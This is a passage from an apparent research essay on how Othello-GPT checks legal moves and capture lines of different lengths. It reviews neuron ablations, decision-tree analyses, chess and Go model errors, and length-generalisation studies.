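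The researcher then tested whether the matching neurons alone were enough to flip the right discs. For each move, the researcher kept the neurons that matched the rules that applied and replaced the activations of all other neurons in the layer with their averages. A probe read which discs the model treated as flipped. Keeping the matching neurons did no better than replacing the whole layer with averages, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched that much of the layer stayed intact.

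The researcher had expected the test to succeed and took its failure as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. The researcher also warned that the code might contain a bug, having checked only one example thoroughly. Even without a bug, the test was hard to pass because L1N421 makes errors that other parts of the model correct, and the test removes nearly everything else, possibly including those corrections.

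Matching is also less reliable for long lines. If a rule applied once in 100,000 positions, 10,000 games would contain only about six examples, and an unrelated neuron could pass the threshold by chance. The write-up doesn't break down the matches or the test results by n. Every rule already has a length, so someone with the code could produce both breakdowns without new experiments.

### Detectors for legal moves

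The evidence on the legality check comes from later layers. The 2024 interim report treated each neuron as a yes-or-no detector, counting an activation above a threshold as a yes. It found 610 neurons that detected groups of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 boards. All the patterns in a group make the same move legal.

F1 combines precision, the share of the detector's yes answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

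F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With perfect precision, an F1 score above 0.99 requires recall above 98%. A neuron can still score that high on a group of lines while missing all the rare ones. Suppose a group contains a one-disc line that occurs on 5,000 boards and a five-disc line that occurs on 20. A neuron that found every one-disc line and no five-disc lines would have an F1 of 0.998. The team says that a good detector should have high recall on each pattern separately, which would rule out such a neuron, but 60,000 boards may include few or no examples of the rarest patterns.

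The team found detectors for 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns when they counted only single-move neurons in layers 4 to 6 with an F1 above 0.99. Including all neurons with an F1 above 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%. The team does not say in the interim report whether the remaining patterns are the long ones, but the counts limit the possibilities.

| | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns with a detector | 779 | 939 |
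| Patterns without one | 257 | 97 |
| Of these, patterns starting on a centre square | 76 | 76 |
| Playable patterns without a detector | 181 | 21 |

The third row assumes that no neuron was counted as detecting a pattern that starts on a centre square, since such a pattern never occurs in a game. At the stricter threshold, the 181 missing patterns could include all 116 playable patterns with k = 5 or k = 6, or none of them. At the looser threshold, at least 95 of those 116 have a detector, but the 21 missing patterns could still include more than half of the 36 with k = 6. A list of the missing patterns would show how many have k = 5 or k = 6.

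Separate neurons for lines of one, two and three discs would fit the idea of learned patterns, while a neuron that covered every length in one direction would be closer to a local version of the rule. A single neuron could do this in principle. If the starting square is empty and the next square holds an opposing disc, the result depends on the first square beyond it that doesn't hold an opposing disc. The line captures if that square holds the player's own disc and fails if it is empty.

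A weighted sum can express the capture rule in one direction if nearer squares count for more. In one workable scheme, the player's own disc adds a certain amount, an empty square subtracts the same amount, an opposing disc adds nothing, and the amount halves with each step outward. The closing disc of a six-disc line would then have 1/32 of the weight it has in a one-disc line. Small inaccuracies in the internal board would therefore give the sum the wrong sign more often on long lines, even though the neuron was applying the correct rule. The published descriptions don't show whether any neuron works this way.

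In a replication on a 6×6 board, one neuron was a clear example of a short-line detector. It responded when F2 was empty, F3 held an opposing disc and F4 held the player's own disc, and it raised the model's probability of playing F2. The researcher also trained probes for captured discs, the latest move and whether the move number was odd or even, but none for line length.

The same replication found that the vector that raises the probability of A1 partly overlaps with the probe's directions for "B2 is yours" and "C3 is mine", which together form a one-disc line. When a longer diagonal makes A1 legal, C3 holds an opposing disc. Raising A1's probability would then push a late-layer probe towards the wrong colour for C3, so probes could be less accurate on long lines even if the model had tracked the disc correctly.

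### Removing the detectors for one line

Singh and colleagues tested whether detectors of this kind affect the model's moves. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column, and randomly assigned one as the target and the other as the control. They set the neurons that respond to the target pattern to zero and measured the move's probability in positions, taken from 500 games, where only one of the two patterns was present.

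| Effect of removing the neurons | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, outer 48 squares | Control, outer 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
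| Top-K accuracy afterwards | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Performance worsens more on the target than on the control by every measure, so some neurons respond more to one direction than another, even when the move is the same. The difference is larger outside the central 4×4 block, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the 12 playable squares in that block share more of their neurons. Top-K accuracy barely changes because it depends only on how the moves are ranked.

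Every pattern in this experiment covers three squares, so k is always 1. The experiment therefore does not test whether the neurons for a one-disc diagonal also handle longer lines on the same diagonal. The results do show that other parts of the model can detect the move, since its probability stays above 10% of the original value in at least about two-thirds of target positions. Some of that resilience may come from the choice of positions, which excludes those with both patterns but not those where a third line could make the move legal.

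The interim report's team had already removed pattern detectors in a similar way, and the effect depended on the layer. In layers 3 to 6, removing them lowered the target move's probability by 1.5% on average and raised that of other moves by 0.03%. In layer 7, it raised the target's probability by an average of 15%, so those neurons seem to make legal moves less probable. The team suspects that the layer 7 neurons help the model spread probability evenly over the legal moves.

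### Tools that favour short lines

Singh and colleagues used decision trees to find the neurons for each pattern. A decision tree predicts a neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether C3 is "yours". They scored each tree by R², the share of the variation in activation that the tree explains. In layer 5, trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons had an R² above 0.7.

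The trees can check at most four conditions in a row, which is enough for a line of two discs but not for a longer one. A neuron that handles only lines of five or six discs could therefore be among the 1,135 that the trees describe less well, where it would look like part of a diffuse computation.

The trees were also biased against rare lines because each final branch had to contain at least 50 training examples. The 6,000 training games have about 354,000 positions, so even with every position included, a pattern that occurred less than once in 7,000 positions could not have its own branch. R² adds to this bias, because a tree can score well by predicting a neuron's response to common short lines, even if it mispredicts the response to rare long ones.

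Singh and colleagues also replaced well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the model's accuracy stayed high. The trees could still fail on long lines, because if such lines are rare in ordinary games, errors on them would hardly affect the average. Error rates by length before and after the replacement would be more informative. If misses rose mainly for k ≥ 3, the original neurons were probably computing something that the trees couldn't represent.

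In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) allowed trees up to ten questions deep. The model played on a 6×6 board, where the longest line has four discs and needs only six questions. Zhang studied sparse features, which are directions in the activations chosen so that only a few are active at once, rather than single neurons. In layer 4, the second-to-last, 74% of the interpretable features needed trees 5 to 10 questions deep. Most of the features in that layer that the trees could not explain appeared to compute which discs to flip and in which directions.

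These results support the concern that shallow trees miss a lot in later layers, but tree depth does not measure line length. A feature that responds to either of two one-disc lines can also need six questions, because the tree may have to check the second line if the first one fails. In the final layer, only 1.8% of the features that replaced neurons had trees with an F1 above 0.99.

Better questions may help more than deeper trees. When Zhang combined 100 trees for each feature, few more features became explainable, and Zhang concluded that the choice of questions was the main bottleneck. For line length, the obvious addition is a question about each whole capture line, such as "does C2 have a downward line of three?" A tree would then need only one question to identify a line of six, the same as for a line of one. Rare lines would still need enough examples, which researchers could supply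 by constructing positions.

### Linking neurons to errors

Researchers could start by checking whether the model makes more errors on patterns without good detectors. For each of the 960 playable patterns, they would measure the F1 of its best detector and the miss rate on single-line moves, then compare patterns of the same length. A higher miss rate among the 181 patterns without a strict detector would suggest that the missing detectors contribute to the errors, as long as those patterns' squares were not harder to track. Both measurements would need enough examples of every pattern, so constructed positions would again help.

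An intervention would give stronger evidence. For example, researchers would find the neurons in layers 5 and 6 that respond to the line that makes C2 legal by capturing C3, C4 and C5. They would then replace those neurons' activations with averages and measure miss rates on this line and several related ones.

| Lines tested | If the neurons detect one pattern | If they cover all lengths in one direction | If the whole board shares them |
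|---|---|---|---|
| C2 downward, k = 3 | More misses | More misses | More misses |
| C2 downward, other lengths | No change | More misses | More misses |
| C2 in other directions, k = 3 | No change | No change | More misses |
| B3 across to F3, the mirror image | No change | No change | More misses |

The tests should use only single-line moves. Testing near-misses as well would show whether the neurons also help the model reject long runs with no closing disc. A probe should confirm that the internal board is unchanged just before the intervention and in later layers.

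Comparisons between lengths need another control. If researchers found ten neurons for a one-disc line and two for a six-disc line, removing all of them would probably cause more errors on the short line because more of its neurons were removed. Researchers should therefore remove the same number at each length and compare the resulting errors with those caused by removing random sets of neurons with similar activity.

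Neurons that don't check lines may also help the model accept moves that capture long lines. The interim report's team found "clock neurons", which respond mainly to the move number, and suggested that the model uses them to judge which squares are likely to be legal at each stage. Edge and corner squares are more often legal late in the game, and every line of six starts on the edge, so the model might accept a move that captures six partly because of the move number. If so, removing the line's detectors would cause few misses late in the game, and near-misses from the same edge squares should produce more false alarms then.

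## Long lines in chess and Go

In chess, a rook moves any number of squares along a row or column, a bishop does the same along a diagonal, and a queen can do either. As in Othello, one rule covers every length. A move of d squares, where d runs from 1 to 7, is legal if the d − 1 squares in between are empty, the last square does not hold one of the player's own pieces, and the move does not leave the player's king under attack.

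Misreading the board has different effects in chess and Othello. Suppose a chess model applies the rule perfectly but misreads each square with probability p. It misses a legal move of d squares if it misreads any of the d − 1 empty squares along the path as occupied, so its miss rate rises as roughly (d − 1)p. If one piece blocks the path, the model allows the illegal move only when it misreads that piece's square as empty, so its false-alarm rate is about p at any distance. In Othello, false alarms rise with length while misses stay nearly flat.

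### Moves through a blocking piece

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer on lists of chess moves. They wrote each move as a starting square followed by a destination, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. This let them give the model the moves so far and a starting square, then read its next prediction as the destination. They did this in 1,000 positions, once with the piece that moved next in the real game and once with another piece chosen at random from those that had a legal move. They left out pawns.

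The table shows how many destinations were illegal. In each cell, the first number is for the piece that really moved and the second is for the other piece.

| Type of error | 15,000 training games | 50,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The piece does not move that way | 168 / 173 | 16 / 15 | 1 / 4 |
| Another piece is in the way | 48 / 90 | 30 / 54 | 10 / 26 |
| The king is left in check | 40 / 80 | 25 / 72 | 12 / 49 |

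A fourth category, destinations that no kind of piece could reach from the starting square, had fewer than five cases for any model.

More data almost eliminated the first type of error but reduced blocked-path errors much more slowly. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the model may mimic how its training data avoids blocked paths instead of learning a general function. They also offer two less interesting explanations for the higher counts in the second column of each pair: the training games contain sensible moves rather than all legal ones, and the other pieces include many more kings. By their definition, a blocked-path error can also mean that the model lost track of the blocking piece.

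The error categories also affect each other. When the researchers added the type of each moving piece to the move lists, the model trained on the smallest set made one error in the first category instead of 168, but its blocked-path errors rose from 48 to 99. The total across the three categories fell by half, so the model probably didn't get worse at detecting blockers. A model that mistakes a bishop for a knight makes an error in the first category. Once it identifies the bishop correctly, it can still choose a move whose path is blocked.

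Toshniwal and colleagues also found that blocked predictions were longer on average than legal ones, and Toshniwal's thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), repeats the comparison. The geometry of the board would produce this difference even without the length effect that the Othello test is meant to find. If a rook stands on a1 and another piece of the same colour on a5, the rook can move one to three squares up the column, and the blocked squares are four to seven squares away. A model that picked squares in the column at random would make legal moves averaging 2 squares and blocked ones averaging 5.5.

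The averages are also based on very few errors. With the largest training set, the model made eight blocked-path errors with rooks, bishops and queens when it moved the piece from the real game, and 24 when it moved another piece. Only one of the eight involved a bishop. The study measured distance but did not vary it while holding other factors fixed.

In the test with other pieces, the model chose a blocked move in 4.5% of cases with rooks, bishops and queens, but only 0.5% with kings and knights. A king moves one square and a knight jumps, so only a piece of their own colour on the destination square can block them. The difference is therefore consistent with trouble checking paths, but it also reflects how many blocked squares each piece has available. Rooks had a higher rate than bishops (6.4% against 1.8%), but 20 errors between them are too few to support a firm conclusion.

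A cleaner experiment would measure the probability a model assigns to the same move with and without one blocking piece, at every distance. As with Othello, a model trained on random games would suit this test best.

### Blocking a check

Long lines also matter when a distant piece attacks the king. The player must move the king, capture the attacker or put a piece in between. Toshniwal and colleagues asked the model trained on 200,000 games to get out of check by moving a piece other than the king. It left the king in check in 7 of 26 cases when asked to move the piece the player moved in the real game, and in 16 of 33 when asked to move another piece.

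*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which chess models train only on games without a check and then face the first check of a new game. This is similar to the earlier proposal to withhold capture lines from an Othello model. One comparison uses 9,988 pairs of moves from 847 games and excludes king moves and captures, so the legal reply must block the attack. Another set contains only checks by a single bishop, rook or queen where every legal reply is a block. Games without a check average 43 moves instead of 70, so the models also see fewer late positions. Other models in the study are trained without targets in positions where the player is in check, which should help separate the effect of missing checks from that of seeing fewer late positions.

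These sets group checks by attacking piece, not by its distance from the king. Sorting them by distance would introduce another confound, because a model could choose a blocking square by luck more often on a longer line. A rook two squares from the king leaves one square on which to block, while a rook seven squares away leaves six.

Other recent chess research addresses different questions. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) attributes illegal moves to overfitting and to differences between training games and the games a model generates, and explores extra training that rewards legal moves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests whether general language models detect illegal positions. Its six types of illegal position include boards with two white kings and boards with too many pawns, but none tests whether one piece can move through another.

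### Ladders in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19×19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

In a ladder, the attacker keeps reducing a group to one liberty, and the defender keeps extending it to get a second. On the small board below, the attacker is x, the defender is o, and it is the attacker's turn.

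```
 . . . . . . . . .
 . . . . . . . . .
 . . . . . . ? . .
 . . . . . . . . .
 . . . x o . . . .
 . . x o o x . . .
 . x o o x . . . .
 . . x x . . . . .
 . . . . . . . . .
```

The group zigzags towards the top right. If the rest of the board is empty, it reaches the edge and the attacker captures it. If the defender has a stone on the point marked with a question mark, the group connects to that stone, gains more liberties and escapes. Players call such a stone a ladder breaker.

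A ladder in Go can be much longer than an Othello capture line, but it doesn't test a legality rule, because every move in it is legal whether or not the ladder works. The player has to predict the result of a forced sequence, which is called reading the ladder, while an Othello player only has to inspect the current board. A network could still judge a ladder without reading it by looking along its path for the nearest stone, much as an Othello program looks for the closing disc, so success on long ladders wouldn't show that the network works through the moves.

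Most strong Go programs combine a network with a search. The network produces a policy, which gives a probability to each move, and a value, which estimates who will win. The search uses both to explore continuations, and each playout typically adds one new position to the search. A ladder across the full board takes about 60 moves, so the search needs at least that many playouts to read it to the end, and more if it explores other moves along the way. Even if the network judged every step equally well, a search with a fixed number of playouts could make more errors on longer ladders.

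*ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports the best-known measurements of mistakes in ladders. ELF OpenGo is an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, and an early version won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The researchers took the decisive position from each of 100 games with ladders that this version had played online, and added rotated and reflected copies. They then tested a new model on these positions throughout its training, with 1,600 and 6,400 rollouts per move. Its mistake rate rose after each cut in the learning rate, then fell again. More rollouts generally lowered the rate, but the model still made mistakes late in training.

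The researchers conclude that the model never fully mastered ladders. They suspect that convolutional networks are badly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations instead. The persistent errors fit that explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. *ELF OpenGo* does not sort the mistakes by ladder length, and both measurements include search, so a mistake could come from the network itself or from the search using its playouts on other lines. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites this result as an example of the flaws in such programs.

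A small experiment on a Go forum shows why the network is worth examining separately from the search. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the user xela tested seven versions of Leela Zero, another open program of this type, with 2,000 playouts each. In a position where the attacker should start a ladder, every network's policy ranked the correct move first, with a probability of 28% for the oldest network (five blocks of layers) and 97% for the newest (40 blocks). During the search, the oldest version then misread the ladder and switched to a worse move.

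In positions where a distant stone broke the ladder, even the oldest network was right, but three medium-sized ones stopped reading after a few moves and made mistakes. The 40-block network got these positions right without reading the ladder. Larger networks were also newer and had trained for longer, so size may not explain the difference. It could still matter because each convolutional layer combines information only from nearby points, and a shallow network may be unable to connect the start of a ladder with a stone across the board.

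xela did not vary the ladder's length. Another user pointed out that the largest network might simply have learned that a black stone in the top right is good for Black in this kind of position. That user suggested moving the stone one point at a time until it no longer breaks the ladder, to see whether the network's judgement changes at the right moment. Moving the breaker along the ladder's path instead would vary the number of moves before the group escapes. A nearer stone may also change the value of other moves, so the comparison would need a similar stone just off the path at each distance.

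*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines Leela Zero's network without search. Of the 256 channels, or grids of numbers, in each layer, one was by far the most important for detecting ladder breakers. It appeared almost as early as possible, given the limited reach of each layer. This suggests that the network uses some of the same machinery for different ladders rather than memorizing each one separately, but it does not show that the channel works equally well at every length. KataGo, a stronger program, would be less useful for this test because its input includes information about ladders.

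### Capturing large groups

Go's rule for capturing groups resembles Othello's capture rule more closely than a ladder does. It applies in a single move, and it is the same for a group of two stones or 50. To apply it, a network has to follow the connections between stones and find any liberties the group has left.

A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* cited positions in which Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group had only one liberty, or would have only one after a certain move. They took this as evidence that networks learn many heuristics that fail in rare cases, rather than a general algorithm for counting liberties. Large groups are rare and have complicated shapes, so group size has confounds similar to those of line length in Othello.

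The commenter also discussed a known method of beating KataGo, in which the opponent captures a large ring-shaped group that the program wrongly evaluates as safe. One possible explanation is that the network passes partial counts from stone to stone and, in a ring, counts the same features more than once. The commenter thought the network was more likely to overcount eyes, the enclosed spaces that protect a group, than liberties. In either case, the network would be using a fairly general procedure that fails on loops, so errors on large groups are not enough to show that it has learned separate patterns.

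### General language models

*ChessQA* (2025) gives general language models the whole board as text for tasks such as listing a piece's legal moves or the squares it controls, so they do not have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. Separate tasks ask the models to update a position after 1–5, 6–10 or 11–15 moves. These vary the length of the game record, not the distance a piece moves, but anyone with the answers to the listing tasks could sort those answers by distance. They would need to exclude pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their own king, because the benchmark counts them as controlling no squares.

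*GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) scored the intermediate reasoning of 17 language models in Othello as well as their results. It does not report errors in turning over discs, by line length or otherwise. Its prompt contains the board and all the legal moves, and *ChessArena* found that supplying the legal moves in chess almost eliminates illegal choices.

Lin and colleagues scored two Othello questions, both about strategy. One asks whether the player can take a corner, and GPT-4o had the highest F1 score, 0.87. The other asks for "wedges", moves between two of the opponent's stable discs on an edge, and no model scored above 0.05. The low scores may partly reflect an unclear definition. According to the appendix, nobody can flip a stable disc, but in the prompt's example White could play D1 between black discs on C1 and E1, and later capture C1 by playing B1.

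The benchmark includes games with winning lines of different lengths. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.66 for finding its own winning moves in tic-tac-toe, which needs three in a row, and 0.25 in Connect Four, which needs four. Connect Four also has a larger board and pieces that fall to the bottom, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of line length. Of five newer models tested on Connect Four, o3-mini scored 0.87 and o1-preview 0.85, while the other three scored between 0.18 and 0.40.

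A direct test would give a model an Othello board and a legal move, ask which discs turn over, and score the answers separately for each length from one to six. The text format would introduce a confound. If the board is written row by row, the line from B3 to F3 is continuous in the text, while its mirror image from C2 to C6 is spread over five rows. Testing both would show how much of the difficulty comes from the text layout.

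## What an error curve can and cannot establish

A line-length test has few enough possible results to interpret in advance. The miss rate may stay flat or rise with line length, and the tested lines may have appeared in training or been withheld from it. The table assumes that the test includes enough long lines to detect a difference, and that the long and short lines are matched for stage of the game and place on the board.

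| Result | Mechanisms it fits | Mechanisms it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar lines, flat | A general rule; a complete table of patterns | A table with gaps among long, rare patterns; a procedure with too few steps |
| Familiar lines, gradual rise | A rule working from a misread board; a table that is less reliable for rare patterns | A rule working from a perfectly tracked board |
| Familiar lines, sudden jump at one length | A procedure with too few steps | A rule limited only by misread squares |
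| Withheld lines, as accurate as familiar ones | A procedure shared across lines | A separate entry for each pattern |
| Withheld lines, clearly worse | Separate patterns; a procedure that training never extended to these lines | One procedure that covers every line |

### Familiar lines

A flat curve on familiar lines is the least informative of these results, because a model that had seen enough examples of all 960 playable patterns could produce one without any general rule. Cao and colleagues similarly argue that a model can choose legal moves and represent the board almost perfectly while relying on memorised statistics. They base this on the model trained on championship games, which often breaks the rules once researchers replace a few of its moves.

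A rising curve is hard to interpret without knowing how steep it is. Independent misreadings can explain a rise of at most about 2.7-fold. If the rise is steeper, comparing rare and common patterns of the same length would show whether rarity is the cause.

A procedure with too few steps should instead fail abruptly beyond a certain line length. A network that had learned only two steps of the doubling fill described earlier would find lines of up to three discs and miss those of four or more. It would miss common long lines as well as rare ones, which there would be no reason to expect if the network used a table of patterns.

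### Lines withheld from training

Success on withheld lines is the strongest behavioural evidence for a shared procedure, because a lookup table has no entry for a pattern absent from training. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) describes success on inputs longer than those in training as a natural test of whether a model has learned the underlying pattern. In Othello, withheld places can serve the same purpose without requiring extra steps.

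*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such success. The researchers trained a transformer to report whether 20 bits were all 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so the model could have ignored them. When the researchers put a 0 among those five, the model still answered correctly every time.

A capture line resembles the lists in Zhou and colleagues' task, since all its conditions must hold, but Othello-GPT processes it differently. In their task each bit is a separate token, and one attention layer can detect a 0 anywhere in the list. Othello-GPT receives moves rather than squares. By the time it checks legality, the squares of a line are directions within a single activation vector, and the known detectors are neurons in the MLP layers, which process each vector separately. Zhou and colleagues note that their result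 does not hold for networks made only of such layers. Othello-GPT may therefore be much less likely than their result suggests to treat an unfamiliar line like a familiar one.

Tests on withheld lines also need matched near-misses, which are the same positions without the closing disc. If the model accepts the move there too, its success on the real lines is not evidence that it uses a rule.

Failure on withheld lines is weaker evidence against rule use than success is evidence for it. Transformers often fail on longer inputs, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that why this varies between tasks remains unclear. Zhou and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy even when a model has approximately learned the right algorithm, because training is noisy and networks compute with limited precision. Variety in training also matters, since their models learned to count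 well beyond the training length when the training sequences varied in length, but not at all when every sequence had the same length.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* studies how long the training examples must be before a learning algorithm can get all longer ones right, and finds a bound that depends on the complexity of the true rule. A learner that always chose the simplest rule might need only short capture lines to infer the rest. Nobody has shown that training a transformer on Othello games favours the simple rule that strongly, so failure on longer lines withheld from training would remain ambiguous.

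### The finite-board objection

One could object that there is nothing left to discover, because every correct legality rule on an 8×8 board is equivalent to a list of 960 checks.

A commenter on the 2024 interim report offered a related defence of Othello-GPT. When an ordinary program with nested loops is compiled, it runs as a long series of local checks. Parallel hardware runs those checks at the same time, which hides the order that made the program recognisable. By this argument, the neurons that Singh and colleagues describe with local logical rules could be parts of a parallel algorithm.

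The commenter suggested that Othello-GPT's heuristics might count as an algorithm if a short description could generate them. The commenter took this criterion from circuit complexity, the study of what networks of simple logical operations can compute. Each circuit accepts only one size of input, so a task that comes in many sizes needs a family of circuits. The family is "uniform" if one program can generate every circuit in it.

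This is a good reply to anyone who treats local neurons as proof that there is no rule, but it is too easy to pass as a test for a rule. Othello-GPT has only one board size, so there is no family of circuits to compare. A short program that loops over squares, directions and lengths can also generate all 960 checks, so a perfect table would pass the test even if the model had learned every entry independently.

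The criterion becomes more useful when the table is imperfect, because a description of the model must then include its exceptions. If a model misses all 36 lines of six discs and nothing else, the description only needs to add "unless k = 6". If it misses 36 patterns scattered at random among the 960, listing them takes about 218 bits, because there are roughly 2²¹⁸ ways to choose them. Regular gaps suggest that the model uses a general procedure with a limit, while irregular gaps suggest that it learned the patterns separately. But irregular gaps might affect every length equally and leave the error curve flat, so researchers should publish the miss rate for each pattern as well as the average for each length.

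The description can also cover the network's weights. If one template, moved from square to square, predicted the weights of most detectors, the model would have a regular structure that we could not infer from its answers alone. Some similarity would arise anyway, since detectors trained separately on equivalent lines would be solving the same problem.

Whether training favours such a structure is disputed. Another commenter doubted that a rule shared across squares would be simpler for Othello-GPT, because the network would still have to repeat the check for every square. Zhou and colleagues propose that transformers tend to handle longer inputs when a short program solves the task at every length. They measure program length in RASP-L, a small language whose operations resemble those of transformer layers. They claim only that the program's existence helps to predict how a trained network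 behaves, not that the network contains the program. But *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that large, randomly initialised transformers are likely to mix many computations together, so a model won't necessarily learn a short program easily just because one exists.

### Flipping discs one move at a time

The same forum discussion included an architectural argument for heuristics. A transformer can't replay the game with one component that updates the board after each move. If Othello-GPT completes its board representation in layer 5, for example, only layer 6 and later layers can read the completed boards from earlier moves, so layer 5 can't use them to calculate the current board.

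If a different layer handled each move, eight layers would reach move 8 at best, with none left to check legality. The commenter concluded that the model must build the current board from partly computed information about the past, such as predictions that are usually right. Neuron L1N421 fits this description because it predicts the result of a capture based on which squares hold discs.

Related experiments support part of the argument. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to track the order of objects through a series of rearrangements. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation in any model, but some models did not rely on guesses alone. These models combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, doubling the length covered at each layer.

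*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that an exact parallel method of this kind exists for every system with a finite number of states, and that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length. For Othello's 60 moves, six rounds would be enough, since each round doubles the number of moves covered and 2⁶ is 64. Having fewer layers than the game has moves therefore does not by itself rule out an exact parallel method.

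Liu and colleagues' general construction is hard to apply to Othello-GPT because its activation vectors grow in proportion to the number of possible states. An Othello board has sixty squares that can be empty, black or white and four that can only be black or white. That allows about 7 × 10²⁹ boards, though games can reach only some of them, and Othello-GPT's vectors have 512 numbers. Two rearrangements of five objects combine into a single rearrangement, which is easy to store, but the combined effect of two Othello moves depends on the discs already on the board, so it may have no comparably short description.

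Some systems have shortcuts that need far fewer layers. Liu and colleagues show that two layers can track a position on a line with walls at both ends after any number of moves. Nobody seems to have found a similar shortcut for Othello or proved that none exists. The architectural argument rules out ordinary replay and makes heuristic tracking plausible, but it does not show that heuristics are the only option.

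The error curve is also not evidence against a general legality check, which uses only the current board and so does not need finished boards from earlier moves. Othello-GPT could track captures with heuristics and still use a general rule to check which moves are legal on the resulting board.

### Tasks where the mechanism is better known

Researchers have measured accuracy by length in simpler tasks and compared the results with other evidence about how the model works. Most of these tasks vary the length of the whole input, whereas a capture line is only part of an Othello position. The comparisons can still show whether researchers can usually infer the right mechanism from this kind of curve.

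Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 simple state-tracking systems, using sequences of 100 inputs. In the best of 20 runs, accuracy exceeded 99% for every system. One task was parity, which asks whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. A recurrent network can solve this by flipping one bit of memory at each 1. The transformers failed on sequences with unusual numbers of 1s, which suggests that they instead counted all the 1s and then looked up whether the total was odd or even. They also failed on longer sequences, while recurrent networks remained perfect. The transformers' almost perfect accuracy on ordinary sequences had not revealed this difference.

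In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. The researchers attributed this to pattern matching, partly because the calculations behind correct answers had appeared more often in a fine-tuned model's training data than those behind wrong ones.

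However, they also proved that accuracy can fall exponentially with problem size when a model carries out the right steps but makes occasional random errors. The decline alone therefore fits both explanations. Those models are now old, but the same problem of interpretation applies to newer ones.

Dziri and colleagues' classification of errors is more useful for Othello than their curves. They distinguish a wrong step applied to correct inputs (in Othello, a misapplied rule), a correct step applied to wrong inputs (a misread board), and a correct result reached by a wrong step (a legal move that the model accepts for the wrong reason). Error rates never count the last kind. In one multiplication test, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error. But the researchers could not inspect the models' activations, so they could not confirm that the written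 working matched the internal computation.

Addition is a closer parallel to capture lines, because a carry can pass through one digit or many. In 381 + 619, it passes through all three. Random sums mostly have short carry chains, just as random Othello positions probably contain mostly short lines. Zhou and colleagues trained models to write the answer either from left to right or in reverse, with labels marking each digit's place. Both versions could add random numbers longer than any in training. On sums with carry chains longer than any in training, the reverse version did well, but the left-to-right version failed completely.

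The left-to-right version improved when the researchers made all carry lengths equally common in training. Researchers could run a similar test in Othello by training a second model on games chosen to contain more long lines. If its error curve were flatter than the first model's, the network would have enough layers to handle those lines, and their scarcity would be a more likely explanation for the original rise. But choosing games this way would also favour the moves that create long lines, so the model might no longer give equal probability to every legal move.

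Li, Guo and Andreas provide the best case for using length curves. Each of their models learned one of two mechanisms. One combined rearrangements in growing groups. The other first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then used grouping to find the rest of the answer. Probes and interventions on the activations always identified the same mechanism in a given model. The length curves also differed by mechanism. In models that used grouping alone, accuracy on the full answer and on its odd-or-even part broke down at the same length, while in the others the odd-or-even part stayed accurate at longer lengths than the full answer did.

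A single curve would not have shown this, so the researchers had to score two parts of the answer separately. That is a good reason to plot both misses and false alarms in Othello. Both kinds of model also lost accuracy sharply beyond roughly the length of their training sequences, so a steep drop doesn't prove that a model lacks a systematic method. Li, Guo and Andreas also warn that matching the expected results is necessary but not sufficient evidence for a mechanism.

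Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) report a more troubling case in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers to sort lists, usually of 16 different numbers. Every model they analysed was perfectly accurate at the training length. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly, while the others failed almost every time. Only the models that needed both layers could sort much longer lists.

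The errors on longer lists probably came mainly from smaller gaps between neighbouring values, rather than from length itself. The numbers come from a fixed range, so the gaps shrink as lists get longer. The one-layer solutions could not sort a run of consecutive numbers even when the list was short. Such runs are rare at the training length, so ordinary tests didn't reveal the weakness. A rising Othello curve could have the same kind of explanation if long lines tend to occur alongside some other rare feature of the board that causes the errors.

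The pattern reversed when Gatmiry and colleagues trained models to find the smallest number in a list, where solutions that needed only one attention layer performed better on longer inputs. Someone who had learned to recognise the two mechanisms from the sorting curves would have mislabelled these models.

| Study | Separated mechanisms at familiar lengths? | Separated them at longer lengths? | Other evidence about the mechanism |
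|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | No, on the best runs | Yes, but did not identify the exact shortcut | Known architectures; accuracy by number of 1s; some attention patterns |
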